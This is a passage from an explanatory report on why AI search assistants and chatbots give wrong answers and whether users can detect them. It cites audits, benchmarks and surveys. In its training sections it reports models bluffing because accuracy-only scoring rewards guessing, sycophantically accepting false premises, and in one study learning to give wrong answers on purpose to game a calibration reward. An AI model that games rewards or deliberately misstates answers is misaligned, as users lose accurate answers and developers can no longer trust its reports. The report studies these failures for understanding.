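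Xu and colleagues got an Overview for only 7.5% of trending political queries in the United States, about half the rate across all their queries. The country, year and mix of queries all differed, and short trending phrases rarely trigger Overviews on any topic, so the two figures do not show a change in policy.

For some searches in Weinbrand's study, Google displayed a message that no Overview was available. This happened most often with political figures and sensitive topics. Users could not tell from the message whether reliable information was scarce, the system had failed or Google had chosen not to answer.

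Covid searches give a clearer sign of a deliberate choice. Aral and colleagues got an Overview for 1% of these searches in 2024 and 66% in 2025. In countries that already had Overviews, the rate for other health searches rose to only about 1.42 times its earlier level. Half of the Covid Overviews had no references, compared with 8% of those on other subjects.

Aral and colleagues link the increase to President Trump's order of January 2025, which ended federal efforts against Covid misinformation online. They say the increase happened "almost overnight", but they measured only in autumn 2024 and from late August 2025, so they cannot date it that closely. The sample also had only 74 Covid queries. Google may have been responding to politics, or it may have become more confident in its answers as the pandemic receded.

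Google has been accused of blocking AI answers about whether Donald Trump shows signs of dementia. The Daily Beast's *Google Accused of Blocking Searches About Trump, 79, and Dementia* reports The Verge's finding that Google returned links and a message that no AI Overview was available. Media Nation's *Google appears to be throttling AI searches* (2025) describes a similar test that included Joe Biden. Neither name produced an Overview, but AI Mode wrote a detailed summary about Biden and gave only links for Trump.

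The difference is real, but we can't tell its cause from two names. Google might be protecting Trump, or it might withhold such summaries for any sitting president, and Biden had already left office. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking the same question about many politicians from both parties, in and out of office, and repeating it on different days.

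## Which errors come from poor training?

"Poor training" can mean that the training text was false or out of date, that it held too little about a language or subject, that developers rewarded the wrong behavior, or that the model got too little practice in judging sources. These faults lead to different errors. For instance, a model that has learned a popular myth will tend to repeat it every time, while a model that never learned a person's birthday may guess three different dates.

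AI companies publish little about how they train their models, so researchers mostly have to infer the fault from the answers.

### False and outdated text

A model that learns to predict what people write also learns their mistakes. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and cite several studies in which language models reproduced errors from their training data. Post-training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Obscure mistakes that developers didn't think to look for are presumably more likely to remain.

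Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false stories, according to NPR. But a new fact check has no effect until developers train a model on it or a search finds it. Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models before and after it wrote about the false claims.

Training text also stops at a fixed date, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* notes, so the model may give answers that are no longer true, such as the name of the previous pope. Web search should correct these errors, and only 1.8% of the errors in Suzgun and colleagues' news test involved confused dates or outdated information. But a model that decides when to search needs some sign that its knowledge may be out of date. Without one, it can repeat GPT-4o's mistake of reporting that Ricky Hatton was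 still alive.

### Subjects with little reliable text

Models learn a fact more reliably when the training text repeats it, so they should make more errors about small places, little-known people and topics covered mainly in languages with few web pages. But the total amount of text in a language is a poor predictor of accuracy. Euronews (2025) describes a test by the newspaper *Les Echos* in which the French company Mistral's chatbot repeated false information about France, President Macron and his wife 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. There is far more English text online, but French pages probably cover French politics better.

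In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) compared subjects as well as languages. They tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten false claims that favored China, five about Taiwan and five about the West. The table shows how often the chatbots repeated the claims when asked questions an ordinary user might ask.

| Subject of the false claim | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
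|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

The subject mattered more than the language. Someone asking about Taiwan in English was more likely to get a falsehood than someone asking about the West in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez think this is because international media cover little of Taiwan's local news, so Chinese state media dominate the sources.

Each subject had only five claims, so the ones about Taiwan may simply have been harder to refute. The chatbots also cited web pages, so the shortage of reliable text may have affected their searches more than their training. Three of the 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did worse in English than in Mandarin.

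### Why guessing pays

Even with excellent training text, a model can learn to bluff if developers reward it for doing so. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for a blank. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 30% sure of its answer can expect this score from guessing:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

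Abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess even if it is only 1% sure. If it has no chance of being right, guessing and abstaining earn the same score, so guessing is never worse.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If developers want a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, they can deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2.) The model that is 30% sure can now expect:

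0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

Abstaining still scores 0, so it is now the better choice. At exactly 75% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining. Above 75%, answering has the higher expected score.

The effect on a whole test can be large. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and is 30% sure of its answer to each of the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it should get about 72 right and 28 wrong overall. If it abstains on them, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Ranking by accuracy puts the guessing model ahead, 72 to 60. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the guessing model scores −12 and the abstaining model still scores 60.

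Kalai and colleagues report a similar result for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The first, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, but it also got slightly fewer questions right.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model each question twice and treated any disagreement between its answers as an abstention. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that this check cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who judged by accuracy alone would therefore reject the check, even though the model gives about three times as many wrong answers without it.

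Web search doesn't remove a model's incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, the model still gains by guessing if the test gives no credit for admitting that the search failed.

### Does the scoring really cause the errors?

Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a test can influence a model that never trained on it. Some tests have a more direct effect because developers also train models on them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When developers use it in reinforcement learning, a response without the right number gets no reward, whether the model bluffed or declined to answer.

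The arithmetic proves only that a model trying to maximize its score should guess, not that scoring caused any particular wrong answer. There is better evidence that training in general affects how often models bluff. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to sort 200 invented species names into "knowledge groups". The instructions allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species, but they assigned a group 33.6% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%.

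No model could have known anything about these species, so differences in knowledge can't explain the range. Size doesn't fully explain it either, since the small GPT-5-nano had the lowest rate, below the much larger GPT-5's 2.5%. The difference probably comes from how developers trained the models to respond when they don't know something, though the test can't show which rewards they used.

### Have developers and benchmarks changed their scoring?

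Some have since 2025, but the change is far from complete. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, whose graders rate answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Even there, admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some hallucinations.

In at least one evaluation in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong answer. This scoring rewards a model for answering when it is more than 50% sure, which may be reasonable for trivia but is a low threshold for a question about drug doses.

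In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test with similar scoring. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model loses no points for declining a question. At first, only four of 40 models scored above zero, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In a later test in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

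*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company also added this test, AA-Omniscience, to version 4.0 of its set of tests and dropped MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test that gives no credit for abstaining.

But a low hallucination rate alone can be misleading. At the time of GPT-6 Astra's result, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. It presumably declined to answer most of the questions, which is safe but not very useful.

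*The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that little has changed, because MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, which it calls the dominant benchmarks, still give no credit for abstaining. But all four date from 2021 or earlier, so they may matter less to developers than they once did.

Researchers have also begun to penalize wrong answers when testing systems that retrieve documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when a system is more than 80% confident. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, because it is meant to measure how they behave for ordinary customers. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess unless guessing would be harmful. Their approach tests whether a model can adjust to the penalty, but they acknowledge that users rarely specify how sure they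 want an assistant to be.

### Penalties in training

Penalizing wrong answers in a test affects a model only indirectly, so some researchers apply the penalty during training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method called TruthRL, which deducts 1 point for a wrong answer and gives 0 for declining to answer. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each size of penalty. The paper's own method lets developers set the confidence target more finely and largely preserves the model's other abilities.

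Systems that read retrieved pages need this kind of training too. *CalibraRL* (2026) tested one model on questions with retrieved text and found that its confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points on average, mostly because it was overconfident. The model gave many wrong answers with more than 80% confidence. If the training reward depends only on whether an answer is right, these errors get the same score as hesitant ones.

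Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately can teach it to give wrong answers on purpose, because if it says it has no confidence in a wrong answer, its stated confidence is perfectly accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some models learned to do this, mostly by abstaining, which the experiment counted as a wrong answer. Their accuracy usually fell. Reward schemes designed so that a wrong answer never earns more than a right one generally reduced abstention.

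These experiments show that developers could train assistants to guess less, but not how many commercial assistants have had such training. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but they attach no numbers to the ranking.

### Training a model to agree

Developers also train models on human ratings. In a common version, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model.

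The result of training a model on human ratings depends on what raters like. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. If raters also prefer answers that match their own opinions, the language model can learn sycophancy. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes sycophancy as a result of this kind of training and warns that it is especially dangerous when a user wants criticism.

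One answer to NPR's question about why Ukraine bombed a monastery might offer military reasons, while another might correctly explain that Russia shelled it. A rater who believes Ukraine did it may choose the first because it answers the question as asked. If raters make enough choices like this, the model learns that accepting a premise earns a higher reward than correcting it. It may then accept a false premise even when it has the right information.

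This could explain some of GPT-5's failures on Suzgun and colleagues' altered questions. But those failures could also come from searching for the wrong thing, and a model can miss a small error even without a tendency to please users. Chatbots also correct some false premises, as all six in NPR's test did with the one about the monastery.

Researchers could isolate sycophancy by giving a model the same pages twice, once with a neutral question and once with one that assumes a falsehood. NPR used both kinds of question, but the chatbots ran their own searches and could have found different pages each time.

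### Learning which pages to trust

An assistant also needs to learn when to doubt what it reads. If developers train a model only with reliable passages, it will get the highest reward by copying whatever it receives. It gets no practice with fake news sites or pages that disagree. A model with this fault should do well on ordinary questions but confidently repeat the claims on a false page.

Chatbots' answers about a supposed petition against Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, fit this description. Asked in Mandarin, Mistral's chatbot said that millions of Taiwanese had signed it, and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, which belongs to a network of fake news sites. A French government agency says that Chinese state media employees run the network. When NPR asked how many people had signed, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers "appear to originate from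 Chinese state media and affiliated accounts".

So at least one chatbot could recognize a doubtful source. But Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of the petition when asked in English, which suggests that the pages it retrieved also mattered. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story. Claude may have relied on them too readily, or better sources may have been hard to find.

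Forum AI's audit found citations of state-controlled outlets in 35% of answers to foreign policy questions, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Such citations aren't always mistakes, since an answer about Beijing's position might reasonably cite a Chinese government newspaper. NPR found that AI answers mostly cited state-linked sites about as often as search engines listed them, so some of the problem lies in the search results.

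Developers can reduce the damage without retraining a model. Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites during conversations and blocks untrustworthy ones. A blocklist won't include a fake site that someone set up last week, so the model still needs some ability to judge whether a page is reliable.

### Did chatbots get worse by refusing less?

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) provides the best-known evidence that chatbots have become too ready to answer. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the refusal rate of ten leading chatbots fell from 31% to zero, while the rate at which they repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%.

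NewsGuard gives two explanations. The chatbots had stopped declining difficult questions, and they had started searching the live web, where they treated unreliable pages as credible. In its report for June, NewsGuard (2025) adds that false claims about fast-moving events can spread before there is any accurate reporting for chatbots to find.

In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and repeated a falsehood in 18% of all responses, or 26% of the answers they gave. If they had answered every question with the same error rate, 26% of all responses would have repeated a falsehood. Answering more questions would therefore explain about half of the rise from 18% to 35%.

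It could also explain the whole rise, if the questions that chatbots used to decline were harder than the rest. The chatbots would have had to get about 55% of the newly answered questions wrong (17 of every 31), which is plausible for questions that a more cautious chatbot had avoided.

Live web access explains the increase less well for at least one product. Perplexity was already answering from web pages when Liu and colleagues audited it in 2023, yet its rate rose from 0% to 46%, according to TechBriefly (2025). It may have found worse pages in 2025 or faced harder questions. Mistral's rate was 37% in both years.

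Results from two single months are also weak evidence of a trend. NewsGuard published results for the two months before August 2025 too, including those in *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Month | Repeated a falsehood | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

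(The debunking figures for the two Augusts are what remains after subtracting the other two columns.)

From June to July 2025, refusals and falsehoods both fell. In August, falsehoods rose by 15 percentage points, almost as much as over the whole year. The June and July audits covered 11 chatbots instead of ten, but the changing selection of false stories probably mattered more. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have reported a rise from 18% to 20%.

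The chatbots also debunked more falsehoods in August 2025 than a year earlier. Users were more likely to get a correct answer, but also more likely to be misled when they would have been better off with no answer.

Audits from 2026 don't show that falsehoods kept rising. In July, the 11 chatbots in Lin and Blachez's test repeated pro-China claims 24% of the time in English, and ChatGPT did so 13% of the time across both languages. That month, the six chatbots in NPR's test, all with web access, fully debunked about three quarters of the false stories. The stories and prompts differed from those used in 2025, so these results don't prove that chatbots improved, but they show that an assistant can search the web and answer most questions while repeating falsehoods less than a third of the time.

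More refusals wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined questions on topics that Beijing considers sensitive. These refusals reflected censorship and are weak evidence of whether the chatbots knew the answer.

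### Errors that good training would leave

Some questions have no answer that an assistant could find. Better training can teach the model to say so, but Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy will never reach 100%, regardless of the model's size or how much it searches or reasons.

Other errors arise because the assistant can't tell what the user means. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The answer may be accurate about cellphones. A well-trained assistant could ask which kind the user meant, but only if it recognized the ambiguity, and users would soon tire of an assistant that checked every word.

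Even a perfectly calibrated assistant, one whose confidence matches its accuracy, gives some wrong answers. If it answers whenever it is at least 90% sure, up to one answer in ten can be wrong. Raising the threshold to 99% would cut that limit to one in a hundred, but the assistant would then decline many questions it would have answered correctly.

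## Can a user see from the answer that it is wrong?

Some wrong answers are obvious. When a Ukrainian broadcaster asked ChatGPT why eastern Germans vote for the AfD party, it replied with a guide to restaurants in Kyiv. In June 2025, Copilot wrote that two astronauts stuck in space would return in February 2025. Both cases appear in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalog of errors from the EBU's study.

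Most errors are less obvious, so readers rely on general signs. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they spot hallucinations. Many said they looked for answers that seemed illogical or unexpected. Some distrusted answers that were too long or detailed, others distrusted ones that were too general, and a few looked for missing sources. The survey did not test whether any of these signs help identify wrong answers.

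### What makes a sign useful?

A feature of an answer, such as a confident tone, helps a reader judge whether the answer is wrong only if it appears at different rates in right and wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. It sounds confident in 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, which makes 855 confident right answers and 90 confident wrong ones. A confident answer is therefore right 855 times out of 945, or 90.5% of the time, compared with 90% for all answers.

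Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, gives the same result in terms of odds. The odds that an answer is right start at 900 to 100, or 9 to 1. The reader multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates at which the sign appears:

9 × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) = 9.5

A confident tone raises the odds that an answer is right only from 9 to 1 to 9.5 to 1. A hesitant tone is slightly more informative, since 10 of the 55 hesitant answers (18%) are wrong. But a reader who checked only those answers would miss 90 of the 100 errors.

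If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a useful warning sign might appear in 60 of the wrong answers and 18 of the 900 right ones (2%). Then 77% of the flagged answers would be wrong, and the error rate among the rest would fall from 10% to about 4%. The sign has to be rare in right answers because they far outnumber wrong ones. If it appeared in 20% of right answers, it would flag 180 of them, and only a quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong.

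### Fluent and confident wording

Users can learn almost nothing from an answer's fluency, because language models write fluently whether or not they have the facts. A confident tone could be more informative if assistants hedged when they were unsure, but in early 2025 they rarely did. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes the Tow Center's test of eight AI search tools. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were wrong on more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

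ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signaled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its 134 wrong answers (89%) came without a warning. Copilot was the exception, declining more questions than it answered. The paid models Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 got more answers right than their free equivalents, but also more wrong, mainly because they gave definite answers when they could have declined.

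Identifying an excerpt is an unusual task, the researchers ran each query once, and companies have since replaced these models. The count of hedges also doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so it shows how rarely ChatGPT gave a warning but not whether answers with a warning were more likely to be wrong.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models without web search on 142 factual questions. The models used a hedge, such as "I think" or "might", in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. If the invented assistant hedged at these rates, about 20% of its hedged answers would be wrong, compared with 10% of all its answers, but 75 of its 100 errors would have no hedge.

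The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Yet they hedged these wrong answers about as often as their other wrong answers. Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or said what the model had assumed.

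Hedges can be more informative if developers design systems to produce them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes an experimental system that combines retrieved text with the model's own knowledge. In versions built on two different models, answers with less certain wording were correct less often. But 67% of the answers from the version built on Alibaba's Qwen contained no hedge.

Some of the students ask the model how confident it is. This may not help much, at least with older models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

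A confident wrong answer can make a well-informed user doubt what they know. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," with nothing in its tone to show that the answer rested on old training data. Perplexity suggested that any such claims probably came from misinformation. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), ChatGPT answered correctly two days after the attack, this time after searching the web.

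### Detail

A model can make up a precise figure or a quotation as easily as it can make up the main claim, but readers may take such details as evidence that someone looked them up. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, the answer included precise numbers that were in neither cited source. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotations and put one under the heading "Key quotes".

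Aral and colleagues describe a more elaborate case, which researchers at the University of Washington had reported. Someone asked two AI search engines, Perplexity and Arc, about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. Both explained it confidently, with graphs and bogus references.

Longer answers may be slightly better on average. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, searched Google with 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. They scored the Overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The correlation between length and score was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even this weak relationship may come from the scoring method, because a longer answer has more room for the points physicians wanted.

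### The number of citations

Agnoli and colleagues found that 320 Overviews with no citations scored about the same for accuracy and completeness as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points). When an Overview did have citations, its score was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported its statements, except for a very weak relationship on shorter questions.

The researchers suggest that the model may rely mostly on stored knowledge, or may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. Either would explain why readers can tell so little about the answer's quality from the citations. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, but in earlier tests it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

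Readers can still use citations to check an answer, but Overviews had none for 17.6% of high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

A long list of links can also make an answer look better researched than it is. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Perplexity how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three in its text.

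Links make people trust an answer more, even when the links are bad. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested this on a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read text from real AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and vaccines, and rated how much they trusted it. Some saw no references. Others saw references that the researchers had randomly made valid or invalid (with broken links or invented sources).

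References increased participants' trust, and invalid ones increased it as much as valid ones. The researchers changed the links but not the text, so the experiment doesn't show that bad links make people believe false statements.

References increased trust most among people without a college degree, people who had not worked in technology, and Democrats. Li and Aral also list people with less experience of AI in their conclusion, but their results show no significant difference by how often people used it. References significantly increased trust in answers about inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about the other six topics, which included vaccines and climate change.

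*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also reports that citations increase trust. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues ran a website where users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and voted for the better one. Over about 12,000 votes, users tended to prefer longer answers and those with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with higher preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, so users may have liked something else about the answers with many citations.

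People judging research answers seem more discerning. *SciArena* (2025), which collected similar votes on questions about scientific literature, found that voters clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging such answers preferred fewer citations from more varied sources. They also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list, a fault readers can see without opening a link.

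### The reputation of the cited site

A reputable site can still have an old or irrelevant page. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was underway in Oxford, citing a BBC News page from 2006. A reader who saw only the BBC's name would have had good reason to trust the claim.

Users can also infer little from a page's reputation about whether the assistant represented it correctly, as Xu and colleagues found. In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues rated the cited pages on two established scales for medical websites. The overviews' own scores correlated only weakly with these ratings (0.10 for one scale and −0.05 for the other).

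An assistant may also credit a respected organization without linking to it. Gemini repeatedly credited the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle in an answer about Trump's tariffs, but none of the links in the answer led there. A reader can at least notice this by comparing the names in the text with the links.

### One-sided answers

An answer with a modest tone or a long list of sources can still be one-sided. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search systems in August 2025, 168 about debates and 135 from experts in various fields. Some systems were in "deep research" mode, in which the assistant searches repeatedly and writes a long report.

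The researchers counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. They counted it as overconfident if it was one-sided and a language model also gave its tone the highest confidence score. They counted a statement as unsupported if no listed source backed it, and a citation as accurate if the cited page supported the statement beside it.

| System | Sources per answer | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Accurate citations |
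|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

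Copilot's answers were almost always one-sided but never overconfident, so a reader could not have told from their tone that they were one-sided. Perplexity's ordinary search, which the table leaves out, was one-sided on more than 83% of debate questions and sounded very confident on more than 90%. YouChat listed about three times as many sources as GPT-5's deep research but had six times the share of unsupported statements.

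The one-sidedness figures partly reflect the questions. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and someone who asks that may want only the reasons. The figures for support are also uncertain, because a language model judged whether sources supported the statements, and it agreed only moderately with human checkers. Perplexity's results look especially odd because more than half of its citations were accurate, yet its sources supported almost none of its relevant statements. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the audit classed as irrelevant.

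A user can expose a one-sided answer by asking the opposite question. GPT-5's deep research gave one-sided answers to both versions of the same debate question, and a user who read both answers would see what each left out.

### Asking again

Asking the same question again is a better test than reading the answer closely. One student told Shoufan and Esmaeil that if the answer changes each time, the model is usually guessing.

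Kalai and colleagues asked models each question twice, and their results give a rough idea of how well this works. For GPT-5, disagreement flagged about two thirds of the wrong answers and one seventh of the right ones. At those rates, it would flag 197 of the invented assistant's 1,000 answers, and 68 of those would be wrong. Of the 803 consistent answers, 32 (4%) would be wrong.

That is much more informative than tone, but the experiment used difficult trivia questions, and the rates may differ for everyday searches. Disagreement also doesn't show which answer is right. ChatGPT gave two contradictory answers about Maduro, and a user would have needed another source to choose between them.

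Getting the same answer again is less reassuring when the assistant is relying on a false page, because it may find that page each time. Asking a different assistant doesn't always help either, since it may have picked up the same false story. Google and ChatGPT both repeated Thomas Germain's made-up story about a hot-dog championship.

### Why so many errors stay hidden

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they are less likely to notice when the answer is wrong. In the health audit, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview's answer included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages. A pediatrician might have questioned that instruction, but a parent who needed to ask probably would not.

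A link also looks the same whether the page supports the claim or contradicts it. Aral and colleagues describe a Google AI result according to which women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. In the cited study, the women who decided against an abortion had the higher risk. Readers could discover the reversal only by opening the source, which few people do.

Omissions are harder still to notice, because the missing information isn't there to check. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. It left out that, according to the cited source, only 29 of the events had enough data for a conclusion. The proportion was therefore 86%, not the 11% a reader would calculate from the answer. Both numbers in ChatGPT's sentence came from the source, and a reader had no reason to suspect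 that a third number was missing.

In the health audit, 89% of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for missing content and 11% were for stated errors. The physicians had written their criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer, so some of the missing content may not belong in an Overview. Stated errors were also hard to spot. Of the Overviews that passed a general check for factual errors, 28% still made a specific claim that physicians had warned against.

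### Are ordinary search results easier to judge?

Ordinary web pages can also be fluent, detailed and wrong. The fake website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals gave exact numbers of employees and storage hubs, and someone who found it through a list of links, without AI, could have believed it.

People may even be less skeptical of ordinary results. Participants trusted the same text less when Li and Aral presented it as AI search than when they presented it as traditional search. This result is less certain than the one about references, because its statistical significance changed in one of the researchers' checks. Ordinary results are not much better sourced either. In the health audit, the top five links scored only slightly higher than the Overviews' sources on four of six quality measures.

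The main advantage of a list of search results is that it can show disagreement between sources. Stephen Punwasi noticed the error about Hulk Hogan because a newspaper headline beneath the Overview contradicted it. An assistant that combines several pages into one answer can hide such a conflict if the answer doesn't mention it.

Some assistants assess their sources where users can see it. Miroyan and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a question in writing before they answer, ranked the pages they found and discarded irrelevant ones. If the product displays this working, a reader can see why the model preferred one page to another. An assistant can also put a warning in the answer, as ChatGPT did when it wrote that the numbers for the petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. That is more useful than a general "I may be wrong", because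 it tells the reader which claim to doubt and why. But an answer without such a warning may still rely on bad sources, as Mistral's answer about the same petition did.

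## Do people check, and what happens when they do not?

Most people know that AI makes mistakes, and most users say they check its answers. Yet browsing records show that they rarely open the cited pages, and in experiments many people act on wrong answers without noticing the errors. Not checking can still be sensible when little depends on the answer.

### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Three of the five researchers work at Google and two at the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the respondents, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does.

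The researchers also asked whether people check the results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable reply, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they check rarely or not at all.

Someone who checks one answer in fifty could truthfully say they check "at least sometimes." Only 25% described comparing the answer with another source. Others meant that they reread the text for tone or grammar, which would not reveal a wrong date. Eleven percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, but most wrong answers from AI search assistants give readers little reason to be suspicious.

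People who don't check gave several reasons. Some use AI only for things that don't matter much. Some trust it, in one case because "it has access to the entire internet". One person checked at first but stopped as their trust grew. Others thought checking would defeat the purpose, including one who wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about AI language tools from −2 to +2. Their agreement averaged 0.89 that the tools can reproduce biases, but only 0.27 that they themselves can recognize the tools' errors. Among chatbot users, 39.5% had come across errors or biased output, and 24.3% weren't sure whether they had.

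These ratings measure confidence rather than skill, so they don't show how many errors people would catch. The respondents also volunteered for the survey and 69% were graduates, so other Italians may feel even less able to spot errors. Users aged 65 and over rated their ability lowest, at −0.10, yet they tended to look up information with chatbots more often, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between respondents.

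### What people click

For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one, though leaving the browser for five seconds counted as ending a session.

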